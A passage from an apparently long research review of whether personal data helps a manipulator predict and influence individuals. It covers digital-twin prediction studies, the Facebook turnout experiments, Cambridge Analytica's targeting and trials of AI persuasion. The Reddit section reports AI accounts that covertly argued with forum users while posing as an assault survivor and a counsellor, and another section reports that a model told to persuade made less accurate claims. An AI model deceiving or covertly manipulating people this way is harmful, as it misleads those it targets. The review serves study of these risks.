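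When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. This fits the forum commenter's view that learning more about a person has diminishing returns.

The results were worse when participants had money at stake. In five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger, the model with interviews and surveys had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.27 using demographics alone and 0.28 when guessing the group's average. When participants played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. So two hours of people's answers about themselves did not help to predict what they did with money in these games.

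Park and colleagues also had the simulated people take part in five published experiments. The simulations generally showed larger effects where real people did, but even the best-informed ones typically exaggerated the effects about fivefold. A campaign that tested its messages on simulated voters might pick a good one but badly overestimate its effect. Five experiments are too few to tell how often simulations would rank even the relative sizes of effects correctly.

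Peng and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They gave each twin its person's answers to over 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, including attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. They scored each answer by how close it was to the person's own, so a twin that answered 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale would score 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748. A model given only demographics scored 0.746, and one given no information about the person scored 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629.

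The correlation across people was a better test because it measures how well the model predicts which people will give higher answers than others. It averaged 0.20 for the full twins and 0.145 for demographics alone. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. The 2024 study reported much higher correlations, but it calculated them across questions for one person at a time. A model can do well on that measure by predicting the same answers for everyone, because nearly everyone rates some things, such as holidays, above others, such as queues.

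Differences in the questions and models may explain why the two teams' results seem to conflict. Park and colleagues predicted answers to a standard survey about politics, religion and work. They estimated that the interviews contained the answer, or a basis for inferring it, for about half of the questions. Peng and colleagues used earlier models and asked about new and often odd topics on which the twins had little directly relevant information. Personal data seems to help most when it is closely related to the question. To predict how Ana will vote on a warehouse, a manipulator would therefore look for what she has said about traffic and jobs, and a long general profile may add very little.

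Newer models can still give generic answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether several models could predict people's personality scores from their writing. Many predicted nearly the same scores for everyone. The best results came from a few combinations of model and trait, and GPT-4 was the most convincing. A low average error can hide this problem because most people score near the middle of most scales. A model that guesses the middle for everyone makes small errors for most people but large ones for the unusually anxious or trusting, whom a manipulator might be looking for.

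### Poor data or unrecorded events

One reading of these results is that the data and methods are still poor, so predictions will improve as both get better. On another, much of what happens to people depends on events that no record could contain. Lundberg and colleagues separate the two sources of error with a formula:

E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))²] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(*f*(*X*) − E[*Y* | *X*])²]

*Y* is the outcome, *X* is everything on record about a person, and *f*(*X*) is the prediction. The first term on the right measures how much outcomes differ among people whose records are identical. No algorithm can reduce it without new information. The second term is the gap between the prediction and the true average outcome for such people, which better methods and more cases can reduce.

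The Dutch contest suggests that this second term is fairly small, at least for births. A version of life2vec and a fine-tuned language model both scored 0.57, just below an older method that combines many decision trees. Training on more than about 100,000 people hardly helped, and the five best register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child. But methods clearly still matter for some tasks. *LifeSentence* (2026) trained a language model on long-running survey data and correctly predicted both the next event in someone's life and their age at the time in 35.3% of cases, about three times as often as the closest deep-learning method. The events included fairly regular ones, such as finishing school, and the model was still wrong in almost two-thirds of cases.

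If the remaining error is mostly in the first term, it matters whether anyone could have recorded the missing information. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families from the American study to find out. One girl, Lola, did much better at school than the best model predicted. An elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning, and her grandparents had provided health insurance, an address near a better school and eventually a home. The survey hadn't captured these ties. A Dutch-style register would have listed the neighbour as one of about twenty neighbours and the grandparents as relatives, but it wouldn't have shown what they did for her.

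Bella had a stable childhood, but her grades collapsed after her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. These events happened after the survey data ended at age nine. Another child, Charles, did badly in the one term that counted because he was attending online school from the basement, where he played video games. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs.

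More data also creates a problem, because adding details makes each person more distinct and leaves fewer similar people to learn from. Even if each of the 12,942 pieces of information were just a yes or no, there would be 2 to the power of 12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

For births, Sivak and colleagues estimated part of the prediction error that is due to chance. They simulated a population in which a model knew everyone's age, partner and intentions, people never changed their minds, and the only randomness came from the biology of conception and pregnancy and from some contraceptive failures. The best possible F1 for the survey was still only between 0.86 and 0.94. The real model scored 0.76, so it could be improved, but chance in reproduction alone accounts for between a quarter and a bit over half of its distance from a perfect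 score. People also change their minds, lose jobs and separate, which would lower the best possible score further.

Both readings are partly right, but the second seems stronger for forecasts over several years and is weaker for a manipulator who keeps watching. The survey ended when Bella was nine, so it couldn't record her father's later death. A company reading her mother's messages would have known about the death within hours and could have acted while the family was in shock. The obstacle in her case was the six-year gap, which a live feed would remove and an old archive can't.

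The economic games don't fit either reading as well. The participants had just described their lives at length, and they hadn't been bereaved or lost a job between the interview and the games. Park and colleagues suggest that people's accounts of their values may not show how they act when money or reputation is at stake. If so, a manipulator would learn more from a record of what Ana did the last time someone pressured her than from anything she has said about herself.

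## Facebook friendship data, from a voting experiment to Cambridge Analytica

Even a perfect forecast of Ana's vote wouldn't change it, so the fifth step is to influence people. A social graph helps most with this if influence spreads along the ties between people. In one case involving Facebook friendships, Facebook and academic researchers measured how a message affected users and their friends. In another, a political consultancy bought data about users and their friends and claimed that it could sway voters. Human organisations ran both projects, and the consultancy used fairly ordinary statistical software.

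### A message to 61 million people

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, every adult in the United States who opened Facebook became part of an experiment. They did so unwittingly, as National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook* points out. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, describe how Facebook divided them at random into three groups:

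- About 60 million users saw a "social message". It encouraged them to vote, linked to a list of polling places, and had an "I Voted" button with a count of the people who had clicked it. It also showed up to six pictures of the user's own friends who had clicked.
- Some 611,000 users saw the same message without the friends' pictures.
- Another 613,000 saw no message.

A click on the button is poor evidence that someone voted, since people may just want their friends to think they did. So the researchers checked 6.3 million of the users against public voter records, which show whether someone voted but not for whom. *Yahtzee* describes the group-level matching procedure they used, which kept the users anonymous.

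The social message raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points compared with no message. The version without pictures had no measurable effect, so the increase seems to have come from showing friends' faces, though the estimate for that smaller group was rough.

The message also affected the friends of people who received it. The researchers counted how often each pair of friends interacted on Facebook and treated the most active pairs as close friends, about ten per user. For each close friend who received the social message, a user was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. The other 139 or so friends had no detectable effect on whether a user voted.

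The experiment was necessary because people tend to choose friends who are like them. *Evidence for complex contagion models of social contagion from observational data* recounts a dispute about research suggesting that obesity spreads between friends. Two friends who both gain weight may have been similar to begin with and not have influenced each other. Another study attributed at least half of the apparent spread of a social media app to this similarity. In the Facebook experiment, whether Chloe saw the message was random, so a difference in turnout among people like Ben must come from what their friends saw.

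Facebook could measure influence because it controlled what people saw and could assign it at random. An archive has no random assignment, so its holder might learn that Ben and Chloe both gamble, but not whether Chloe got Ben into it.

### From a fraction of a percent to 340,000 votes

Facebook repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election, and *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports the results. The table shows the effects in percentage points and the estimated number of extra votes.

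| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of receiving the message | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Effect of each close friend who received it | 0.224 | 0.10 |
| Extra votes from the message itself | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Extra votes through close friends | 280,000 | 180,000 |
| Total | 340,000 | 270,000 |

The direct totals come from a simple calculation:

extra votes = effect × matched users who received the message / share of voters covered by the records

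The voter records came from 13 states with about 40% of the country's registered voters, so the researchers divided by 0.40 to estimate national totals. For 2010, the direct effect gives roughly 0.0039 × 6.3 million / 0.40, or about 61,000 votes. To estimate the votes that came through friends, they replaced the direct effect with the effect per close friend times the number of close friends. For 2012, this gives 0.001 × 5 × 14.5 million / 0.40, or about 181,000 votes. In both years they assumed that the message had no effect on users they couldn't match to a voter record, so the true totals may be higher.

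The margins of error are wide. The 95% range for the direct effect in 2010 is about 0.06 to 0.72 points, or 9,000 to 114,000 votes. The effect per close friend was 0.224 points, above the range of −0.181 to 0.174 that chance alone would usually have produced.

The 2012 result was also close to the limit of what the researchers could detect. Turnout was 74.08% among people assigned to receive the message and 73.91% among those who weren't, and chance could explain that gap. The effect became statistically significant, at 0.24 points, only after the researchers adjusted for who had voted in 2010. Two experiments with similar results make it fairly likely that the effect is real, but its size is still uncertain.

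An effect of 0.39 percentage points means that about four extra people vote for every thousand who see the message, and nobody can tell which four. That would be almost useless to someone who needs Ana's vote, but it could matter in an election as close as Florida's in 2000, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes. A company that reminded only one party's likely supporters to vote could help that party without changing anyone's opinion. Facebook didn't do this in either experiment, and neither experiment measured whom people voted for.

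*The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)*, a recent study, tested such voting reminders on 267 people who used a simulated version of Facebook. The number who had heard of a coming special election rose from 55 to 131, compared with a rise from 44 to 50 in a control group of the same size. But greater awareness does not necessarily raise turnout, since the 2010 message without friends' faces informed people about the election and left turnout unchanged.

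### Predicting what will spread

Hibbard's fictional company Omniscience can forecast which ideas will spread by word of mouth. Researchers have tested how far this is possible by studying cascades, in which one person shares a post, some of their contacts reshare it, and so on.

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to predict the size of cascades on Twitter. They had an exceptional amount of data on the users, the content and how earlier posts had done, but their best models explained less than half of the variance in cascade size. That is an R² below 0.5, the same measure the life-outcome contests used, and it means the typical error was less than 29% smaller than from guessing the average size every time (√0.5 ≈ 0.71).

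As with life outcomes, the cause could be poor data and models or chance in the process itself. To separate the two, the researchers simulated the spread of posts through an artificial network similar to Twitter, where a few users have a huge following. The realistic limits on accuracy in the simulation were close to what they had achieved with real data, which suggests that better data would help only modestly. They expect even lower limits in other social systems, where data is harder to get.

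Chance can make even a perfect model's forecasts wrong. Suppose Chloe has 10,000 followers and shares one in five of the jokes she sees, at random. She sees two equally good jokes and shares only the first. A model that knows the 20% probability exactly will forecast an average of 2,000 readers for each joke, but the first gets 10,000 and the second gets none.

Forecasts improve once a cascade is under way. In *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) predicted whether a cascade of photo shares on Facebook that had reached a certain size would double. They report strong results, which improved as they observed more shares. The speed and shape of the early sharing were among the best clues. Early on, photos that many people shared directly from the original tended to spread further than photos passed along a chain. When the same photo started several separate cascades,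 their sizes varied widely, but the researchers could still predict which would be the largest.

So Hibbard's assumption is only partly right about forecasts made in advance, but a company like Omniscience might not need them. It could release a hundred versions of a message, see which begin to spread in the first hour, and promote those. That requires a live view of the network and a way to post to it. Someone with only an archive would have to rely on the weaker advance forecast.

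### How one quiz collected data on friends

The Cambridge Analytica case began with an app. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), the UK's data regulator, reconstructed the case in a final letter to Parliament after reviewing 42 computers, 31 servers and over 300,000 documents.

Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, ran a Facebook app called thisisyourdigitallife, which included a personality quiz. About 300,000 people used it and authorised it to read their Facebook data. Facebook's rules at the time also let an app collect data about a user's friends, unless those friends had blocked this in their privacy settings, so Kogan could get data about people who had never heard of the app. Facebook estimates that the app collected data on up to 87 million people, or about 290 for each person who used it.

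Facebook tightened its rules in April 2014 and refused Kogan's request for longer access in May, but it let the app keep running for a transition period. In June, Kogan's company agreed to sell the data, or scores derived from it, to SCL Elections. The SCL group, which traded mainly as Cambridge Analytica, eventually received data on about 30 million registered US voters. The well-known figure of 87 million is the number of people whose data the app collected.

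The two companies then linked the Facebook data to voter and consumer files, using people's names, dates of birth and locations. This was far easier than the deanonymisation that Lermen and colleagues tested, because most people use their real names on Facebook. An inventory from September 2015 also lists a database of the friendships among 30 million people, so Cambridge Analytica had a large social graph. However, the ICO's letter describes the company grouping similar people as targets for advertising. It describes no plan to have friends deliver the messages, although the data had been obtained through friendships.

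### What likes reveal

The app combined quiz answers with "likes", the pages and posts that a user has marked with Facebook's Like button. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, had shown how much likes can reveal. (Michal Kosinski never worked for Cambridge Analytica, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, his employer.)

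The researchers had the likes of 58,466 volunteers, who had also filled in profiles and taken psychological tests. They made a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 likes. Most of its cells were empty, so they used a standard technique to compress the columns into 100 components, each of which represents a pattern of likes that tend to go together. They then fitted an equation for each trait, such as

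age = α + β₁*C*₁ + β₂*C*₂ + … + β₁₀₀*C*₁₀₀

Here each *C* is a person's score on one component, and the βs are weights learned from the data. The researchers tested the equations on volunteers they had left out of the fitting.

Given one Democrat and one Republican, the model correctly identified which was which 85% of the time. The figure was 88% for a gay man and a straight man, 95% for a black and a white American, and 60% for someone whose parents had separated before they were 21 and someone whose parents hadn't. Few of these predictions relied on obvious clues. For example, less than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page.

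These percentages overstate how well the model would identify people in a real population, because random guessing would score 50% and real groups are rarely equal in size. Only 4.3% of the men in the sample were gay. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, two-thirds of the men flagged by a cut-off that finds half of the gay men would not be gay.

Personality was harder to infer. The correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.43 for openness to new experiences, 0.40 for extraversion, and lower for the other main traits. A correlation of 0.40 accounts for 16% of the variation between people. A later meta-analysis, cited in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, found broadly similar correlations of between 0.29 and 0.40 for the five standard traits. Personality questionnaires are themselves imprecise,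 which limits how high these correlations can go. When the volunteers took the same test twice, their openness scores correlated at only 0.50.

### What Cambridge Analytica claimed

According to *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, promoted the company's supposed success at moving voters from one candidate to another by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. The company boasted in its marketing material of "over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans".

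The ICO thought this might be an exaggeration. The largest datasets in the 2015 inventory covered 160 million people, and the Facebook likes covered 30 million. Someone who appeared in all the main voter, consumer and Facebook datasets would have had about 4,100 data points, but most people would have had far fewer.

The methods were also ordinary. Staff downloaded free, widely used data science libraries, tried several kinds of model, and kept whichever predicted best. The ICO saw no proprietary technology in this work. It judged that the models were probably much less accurate for people outside the data used to train them. Internal messages showed that some staff also doubted the predictions and worried that their leaders' public statements didn't match what the company did.

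The ICO found that Cambridge Analytica was not involved in the Vote Leave campaign in the 2016 referendum on Britain's membership of the European Union, although *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* says that it was. The data that Kogan supplied concerned US voters, so nobody could have used it in the referendum. Cambridge Analytica seems only to have analysed some UK Independence Party membership data for a different campaign, Leave.EU. The confusion is common and understandable, because Vote Leave hired AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm that also worked closely with SCL.

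### Advertising trials

The case raised the question of whether matching messages to personality works. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) tested this with real Facebook advertisements in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*. Facebook didn't let advertisers choose an audience by personality, so the researchers chose people by likes that tend to go with a trait. For instance, they counted a woman who liked the science-fiction series *Stargate* as an introvert.

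The first trial advertised a beauty retailer to women. Some advertisements aimed to appeal to introverts and others to extraverts, and each kind went to both audiences. The campaign reached 3.13 million people and led to 390 purchases. Women who saw an advertisement that matched their supposed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy, although they were no more likely to click. Matching produced about one extra purchase for every 19,000 women reached.

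The figure of 1.54 compares a matched message with a mismatched one, but a sensible advertiser who knew nothing about personality would simply send everyone the better advertisement. The trial's own figures allow that comparison. They work out as follows, in purchases per million women reached:

| Audience | Advertisement for introverts | Advertisement for extraverts |
|---|---|---|
| Introverts | 159 | 81 |
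| Extraverts | 114 | 144 |

The retailer would have made about 136 sales per million if it had sent everyone the introverts' advertisement, and 151 if it had matched advertisements to personality. The gain from personalisation is therefore about 11%, not 54%. All of it comes from extraverts, among whom sales were 114 per million with the introverts' advertisement and 144 with their own, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance.

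The second trial advertised a crossword app with two advertisements, one written for people with high openness and one for people with low openness. Users who saw the advertisement that matched their personality were 1.31 times as likely to install the app. But the low-openness advertisement was more than twice as effective as the other one among people with low openness and slightly more effective among people with high openness, so sending it to everyone would have produced about 6% more installations than matching did. In the third trial, the researchers wrote a calmer advertisement for a puzzle game whose players tend to be introverts. It led to about 1.2 times as many installations per person reached as the company's usual advertisement. This trial had only one audience, so it's hard to tell whether the new advertisement did better because it suited introverts or because it was better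 in general, though Matz and colleagues say they have evidence that general appeal doesn't explain the whole effect.

Critics raised a different problem. Facebook's software decides who within an audience sees each advertisement, and it tries to find the people most likely to respond. Two advertisements aimed at the same audience may therefore reach different people, and a difference in sales could reflect who saw the advertisement as well as what it said. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, show that this affects advertising platforms' own testing tools in general, and that advertisers can't detect how the platform has chosen the users. In the crossword trial, the four combinations of advertisement and audience each reached between 8,926 and 29,277 people, so delivery was uneven.

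In *Reply to Eckles et al*, the researchers accept that such software can threaten the validity of field studies, but they consider it unlikely to explain their pattern of results. Their reasoning is plausible, because the software would have had to find better customers specifically when message and personality matched. They also argue that their method understates what targeting could do, since it used one like per person instead of a full profile. Neither argument affects the comparison with the best single advertisement.

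### Whether it changed any votes

The misuse of personal data is well established. Kogan's app took data from millions of people without their consent, and his company sold the data for political use. The ICO fined Facebook £500,000 for a "lack of transparency and security issues", as quoted in WiredGov's *ICO reports on data in political campaigning* (2018). The authorities also barred Nix for seven years from serving as a company director.

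Nobody has shown that the targeting changed votes. The ICO suspected that some of the data played a part in the 2016 US presidential campaign, and it found that SCL had placed Facebook advertisements informed by its profiles. But it could not determine which of Kogan's data, if any, went into a particular part of a campaign. The Society for Computers and Law's *ICO Report on its Investigation into the Use of Data Analytics* (2018) quotes Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, as writing that "we may never know" whether anyone was unknowingly influenced. To measure the effect, Cambridge Analytica would have needed to withhold its advertisements from a random group of voters, much as Facebook did in 2010, and the ICO's letter mentions no such test.

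Experiments since then suggest that matching political messages to personality can have some effect. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that personality-matched political advertisements remained more persuasive than others even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting. But an advertisement's persuasiveness in a study is weak evidence of how someone will vote weeks later, after hearing from both sides and from their friends.

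The lack of proof doesn't mean the effect was zero. Facebook needed millions of users and a control group to detect the 0.39-point effect in its own experiment. A consultancy's advertisements could have had an effect of that size without anyone, including the consultancy, being able to detect it afterwards.

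## Trials of AI persuasion and deception tailored to the person

Cambridge Analytica sent ready-made advertisements to groups of similar people. A language model can write a new message for each person and answer their objections, so trials with language models better test whether information about a person makes them easier to influence. In the trials so far, an AI wrote the messages, but researchers chose the aim and decided what information the AI would have about each person.

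### The personalisation gain

Showing that an AI can persuade people doesn't show that their personal data helped, so a trial also has to measure the personalisation gain:

gain = average effect of tailored messages − average effect of the best untailored message

The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) argues that it isn't very interesting to ask whether tailoring can work at all. A persuader with personal data has more options than one without, and can always ignore the data. The useful questions are which data helps and by how much. But a real persuader can also use the data badly, which makes the measured gain negative.

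Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested tailored persuasion in 600 short online debates with 900 participants. Each participant argued for or against a proposition, such as making students wear school uniforms, against either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

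The table shows how the odds of agreeing more with the opponent's side compared with debates between two people without personal data.

| Opponent | Change in odds |
|---|---|
| Person with personal data | −15.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% |

Only the last figure was statistically significant. Odds 1.812 times as high mean that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties (1.812 / 2.812).

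But the 81.2% combines two changes, since it compares a machine that has the data with a person who doesn't. To isolate the effect of the data, GPT-4 has to be compared with itself:

1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.487

The data raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%. By the same conversion as before, GPT-4 with the data would beat GPT-4 without it about 60% of the time. This estimate is imprecise because only 150 people debated each version. The 95% range for the increase runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the data may have helped a great deal or not at all.

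The original article called this difference significant (P = 0.04). In *Author Correction* (2026), published in September, Salvi and colleagues reported a calculation error and corrected the value to 0.07. They now say that this comparison can't establish an advantage from personalisation. Many accounts of the study predate the correction, so the stronger claim still circulates.

### Tailoring compared with facts and training

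Earlier experiments had mostly found that tailoring made messages little or no more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write political messages for individual users in real time. The messages were persuasive, but no more so than untailored ones. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed with their critics that this didn't prove tailoring ineffective, and said that later models might do better. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

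Other studies matched messages to people's psychology instead of their demographics and found a gain. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports that political advertisements were more effective when matched to personality, and the survey of persuasion research found a small but measurable gain from such matching. In 2024 Sandra Matz and colleagues, who had run the Facebook advertising trials, found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles also increased their willingness to pay or donate.

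The largest trial, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), measured the gain from tailoring fairly precisely. Nineteen language models tried to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average.

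The researchers personalised these conversations in three ways. The simplest was to give the model the participant's starting rating and their written explanation of it. The other two also used nine facts about the participant, such as age and political party. One used this information to train the model, and the other used it to train a second model that picked the most promising reply. Across all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% range 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. The average effect of a conversation was 9.4 points.

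Several other changes made a larger difference.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply: commercial models | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply: open models | 2.32 |
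| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.94 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 |

The number of factual claims in a conversation best predicted how persuasive it was. Each extra claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion, so personalisation had about the same effect as adding one or two claims. The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%, although deliberately inventing facts did not increase persuasion further.

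Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that personalisation matters less than a model's size, training and instructions. That seems right for the open models, but personalisation did nearly as well as special training for the commercial models that a manipulator might actually use (top two rows of the table).

The untailored models could also learn about people during the conversation. Someone who talks to an AI for nine minutes usually reveals what worries them about a policy, and the AI can respond to that. The 0.43 points therefore measure what the data added beyond what the model learned by talking to the person. This fits the forum commenter's guess that a language model could find out enough about someone just by talking to them.

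The number of claims may also explain why Salvi's team found a larger (though uncertain) gain. They told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. Knowing which points will matter to the listener helps a persuader that can make only two or three, but one that can make 25 will probably include a good one by chance. No trial has tested this explanation directly.

### Champion debaters and a charity appeal

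*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders across 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions and again used a scale from 0 to 100.

| Persuader | Effect in points |
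|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of an online panel | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13 to 14 |

The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and reply length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

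A fourth experiment tested whether AI could persuade people to give away real money. Participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity Save the Children, and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to donate. Compared with people who'd had an unrelated chat, those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. Canvassers may well do better on a doorstep than in a chat window, and £1 is a small sum, but this is good evidence that AI can influence what people do as well as how they answer a survey.

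None of these experiments varied how much the AI knew about people, so they don't measure how much personalisation helps. If anything, they suggest the archive is less necessary, because the AI beat every group of humans by giving strangers more information.

### How long the effects last

When researchers contacted some participants in the 2025 trial again after a month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 participants from their later study rate the same policies again, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months. The researchers did not detect that those who had talked to the AI gave more of it than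 the others.

An effect that shrinks by about 85% within a year is a serious problem for anyone trying to steer a society's opinions over the long term, but it matters much less for a single decision. If the planning committee votes on the warehouse on Tuesday, the company needs Ana's opinion to hold only from Monday night until the vote.

Repeated conversations might also renew the effect, or people might grow tired of them, a question Hackenburg and colleagues list for future research.

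### The Reddit experiment

All these participants had agreed to take part in a study. Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to avoid that limitation by testing AI persuasion on people who hadn't agreed, on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to The Decoder, the researchers' AI accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months.

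The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three treatments. A generic version of the AI was given only the post. A second version was trained on comments that had previously done well in the forum. For the personalised version, another language model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their posting history. This is close to the archive scenario because the personal data came from old posts, not a questionnaire.

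Success meant receiving a "delta", a symbol that posters award to a comment that has changed their view. The AI accounts received 137. The Decoder reports that the personalised version was the most persuasive, but several things make this weak evidence for a personalisation gain:

- A ranking doesn't give the size of the gap. If the deltas had been spread evenly, each version would have received about 46, and chance alone would quite often produce a difference of ten between two versions.
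- People who post on ChangeMyView are asking to hear the other side, so they're probably easier to persuade than most.
- The AI also lied about who it was. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes accounts that posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Some posters may have given a delta because they believed the speaker had lived through the subject under discussion.

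Independent researchers have also had little chance to check the results. The university said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

The ethical objection is mainly about consent. Posters, some of them discussing painful subjects, believed they were talking to people while the researchers used AI to infer their ethnicity and politics. The researchers had approval from an ethics committee and read every AI-generated comment before it was posted. The university at first stood by the approval but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university later said it was investigating how the team had conducted the research.

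The design had some scientific value because the posters weren't paid for their attention and human commenters competed with the AI to persuade them. But it's hard to see how anyone could get that kind of evidence about covert persuasion with the subjects' full consent.

### What the persuasion trials leave out

The trials could understate how persuasive the AI in this scenario would be, because the AI they tested knew so little about each person. Six demographic facts don't reveal how Ana voted on the last warehouse, and none of the trials gave the AI a map of anyone's ties or a secret about a relative. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), which reviews the conflicting results, suggests that tailoring may need richer psychological information, such as personality or moral values. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that most of the research concerns public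 policy and people in the United States and Britain. Facts about someone's life may matter more in personal decisions, such as whether to lend a cousin money, than in opinions about policy.

The persuaders in these trials were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade. In the Facebook voting experiment, only close friends had a detectable effect on each other's turnout, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. The trials therefore don't test the main thing a social graph would add, the choice of messenger.

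Averages may also hide large gains for a few people. If personal data made no difference to 19 people in 20 and added 8.6 points for the twentieth, the average gain would be only 0.43 points. A manipulator who could identify that twentieth person in advance would find personal data far more useful than the average suggests.

However, a manipulator would struggle to reproduce the trials' favourable conditions. In the 2026 study, participants earned about £12 an hour and spent a median of 14 minutes discussing policy with one partner. Most people wouldn't spend that long discussing policy with an unknown account. An AI also needs a way to reach its target, and platforms can require users to verify their identity.

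The participants also heard only one side during the conversation. Ana would also hear from residents and colleagues, and perhaps from an AI working for the warehouse's opponents. Two equally good persuaders might largely cancel each other out. A small gain from personalisation could then decide the outcome, although the total effect on Ana would be much smaller than in the trials.

### AI systems that remember people

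Hibbard's fictional companions would talk to people for years. The closest trial with real people, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), lasted five days. The Google DeepMind study had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the third's had no information from earlier days.

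People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed and said they were more willing to follow its advice. Memory and profiles did not make people feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of the impossible suggestions it offered in a test at the end. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons, so it could easily be chance.

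Both personalised groups reported taking less of the chatbot's advice on the first day than the third group did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may dislike a chatbot that seems to know them before they have got to know it. But the memory of the chatbot that had one was still empty on the first day. The researchers acknowledge that its instructions on how to personalise may have caused the difference.

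Memory may also have led people to open up faster, which would help a manipulator more. The amount of personal information they revealed rose faster from day to day when the chatbot remembered them, though the difference was modest and this finding was exploratory too. If it holds up, a companion with a memory could gradually collect facts that no database contains.

The study measured closeness and advice, and the chatbot had no hidden goal to push anyone towards. The study was designed to detect moderate effects, so it could have missed a gain as small as 0.43 points out of 100.

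Other recent work on memory uses simulated people. *MERIT* (2026) describes an agent that tries to persuade the same persona in conversations over several years. The agent keeps separate records of past conversations, the persona's current trust and receptiveness, which strategies have worked, and how the persona negotiates. In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), models that could see a client's full profile were significantly more persuasive, but another model judged the conversations. The tests by Park and colleagues showed that simulated people are a poor guide to the size of such an effect.

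### One click instead of a changed mind

A manipulator can sometimes succeed without changing someone's opinion. In phishing, an attacker sends a deceptive message to get someone to open a link or reveal information. Spear phishing tailors the message to a particular person. The deception only has to work once, for a few seconds, so it hardly matters if its effect fades within a month.

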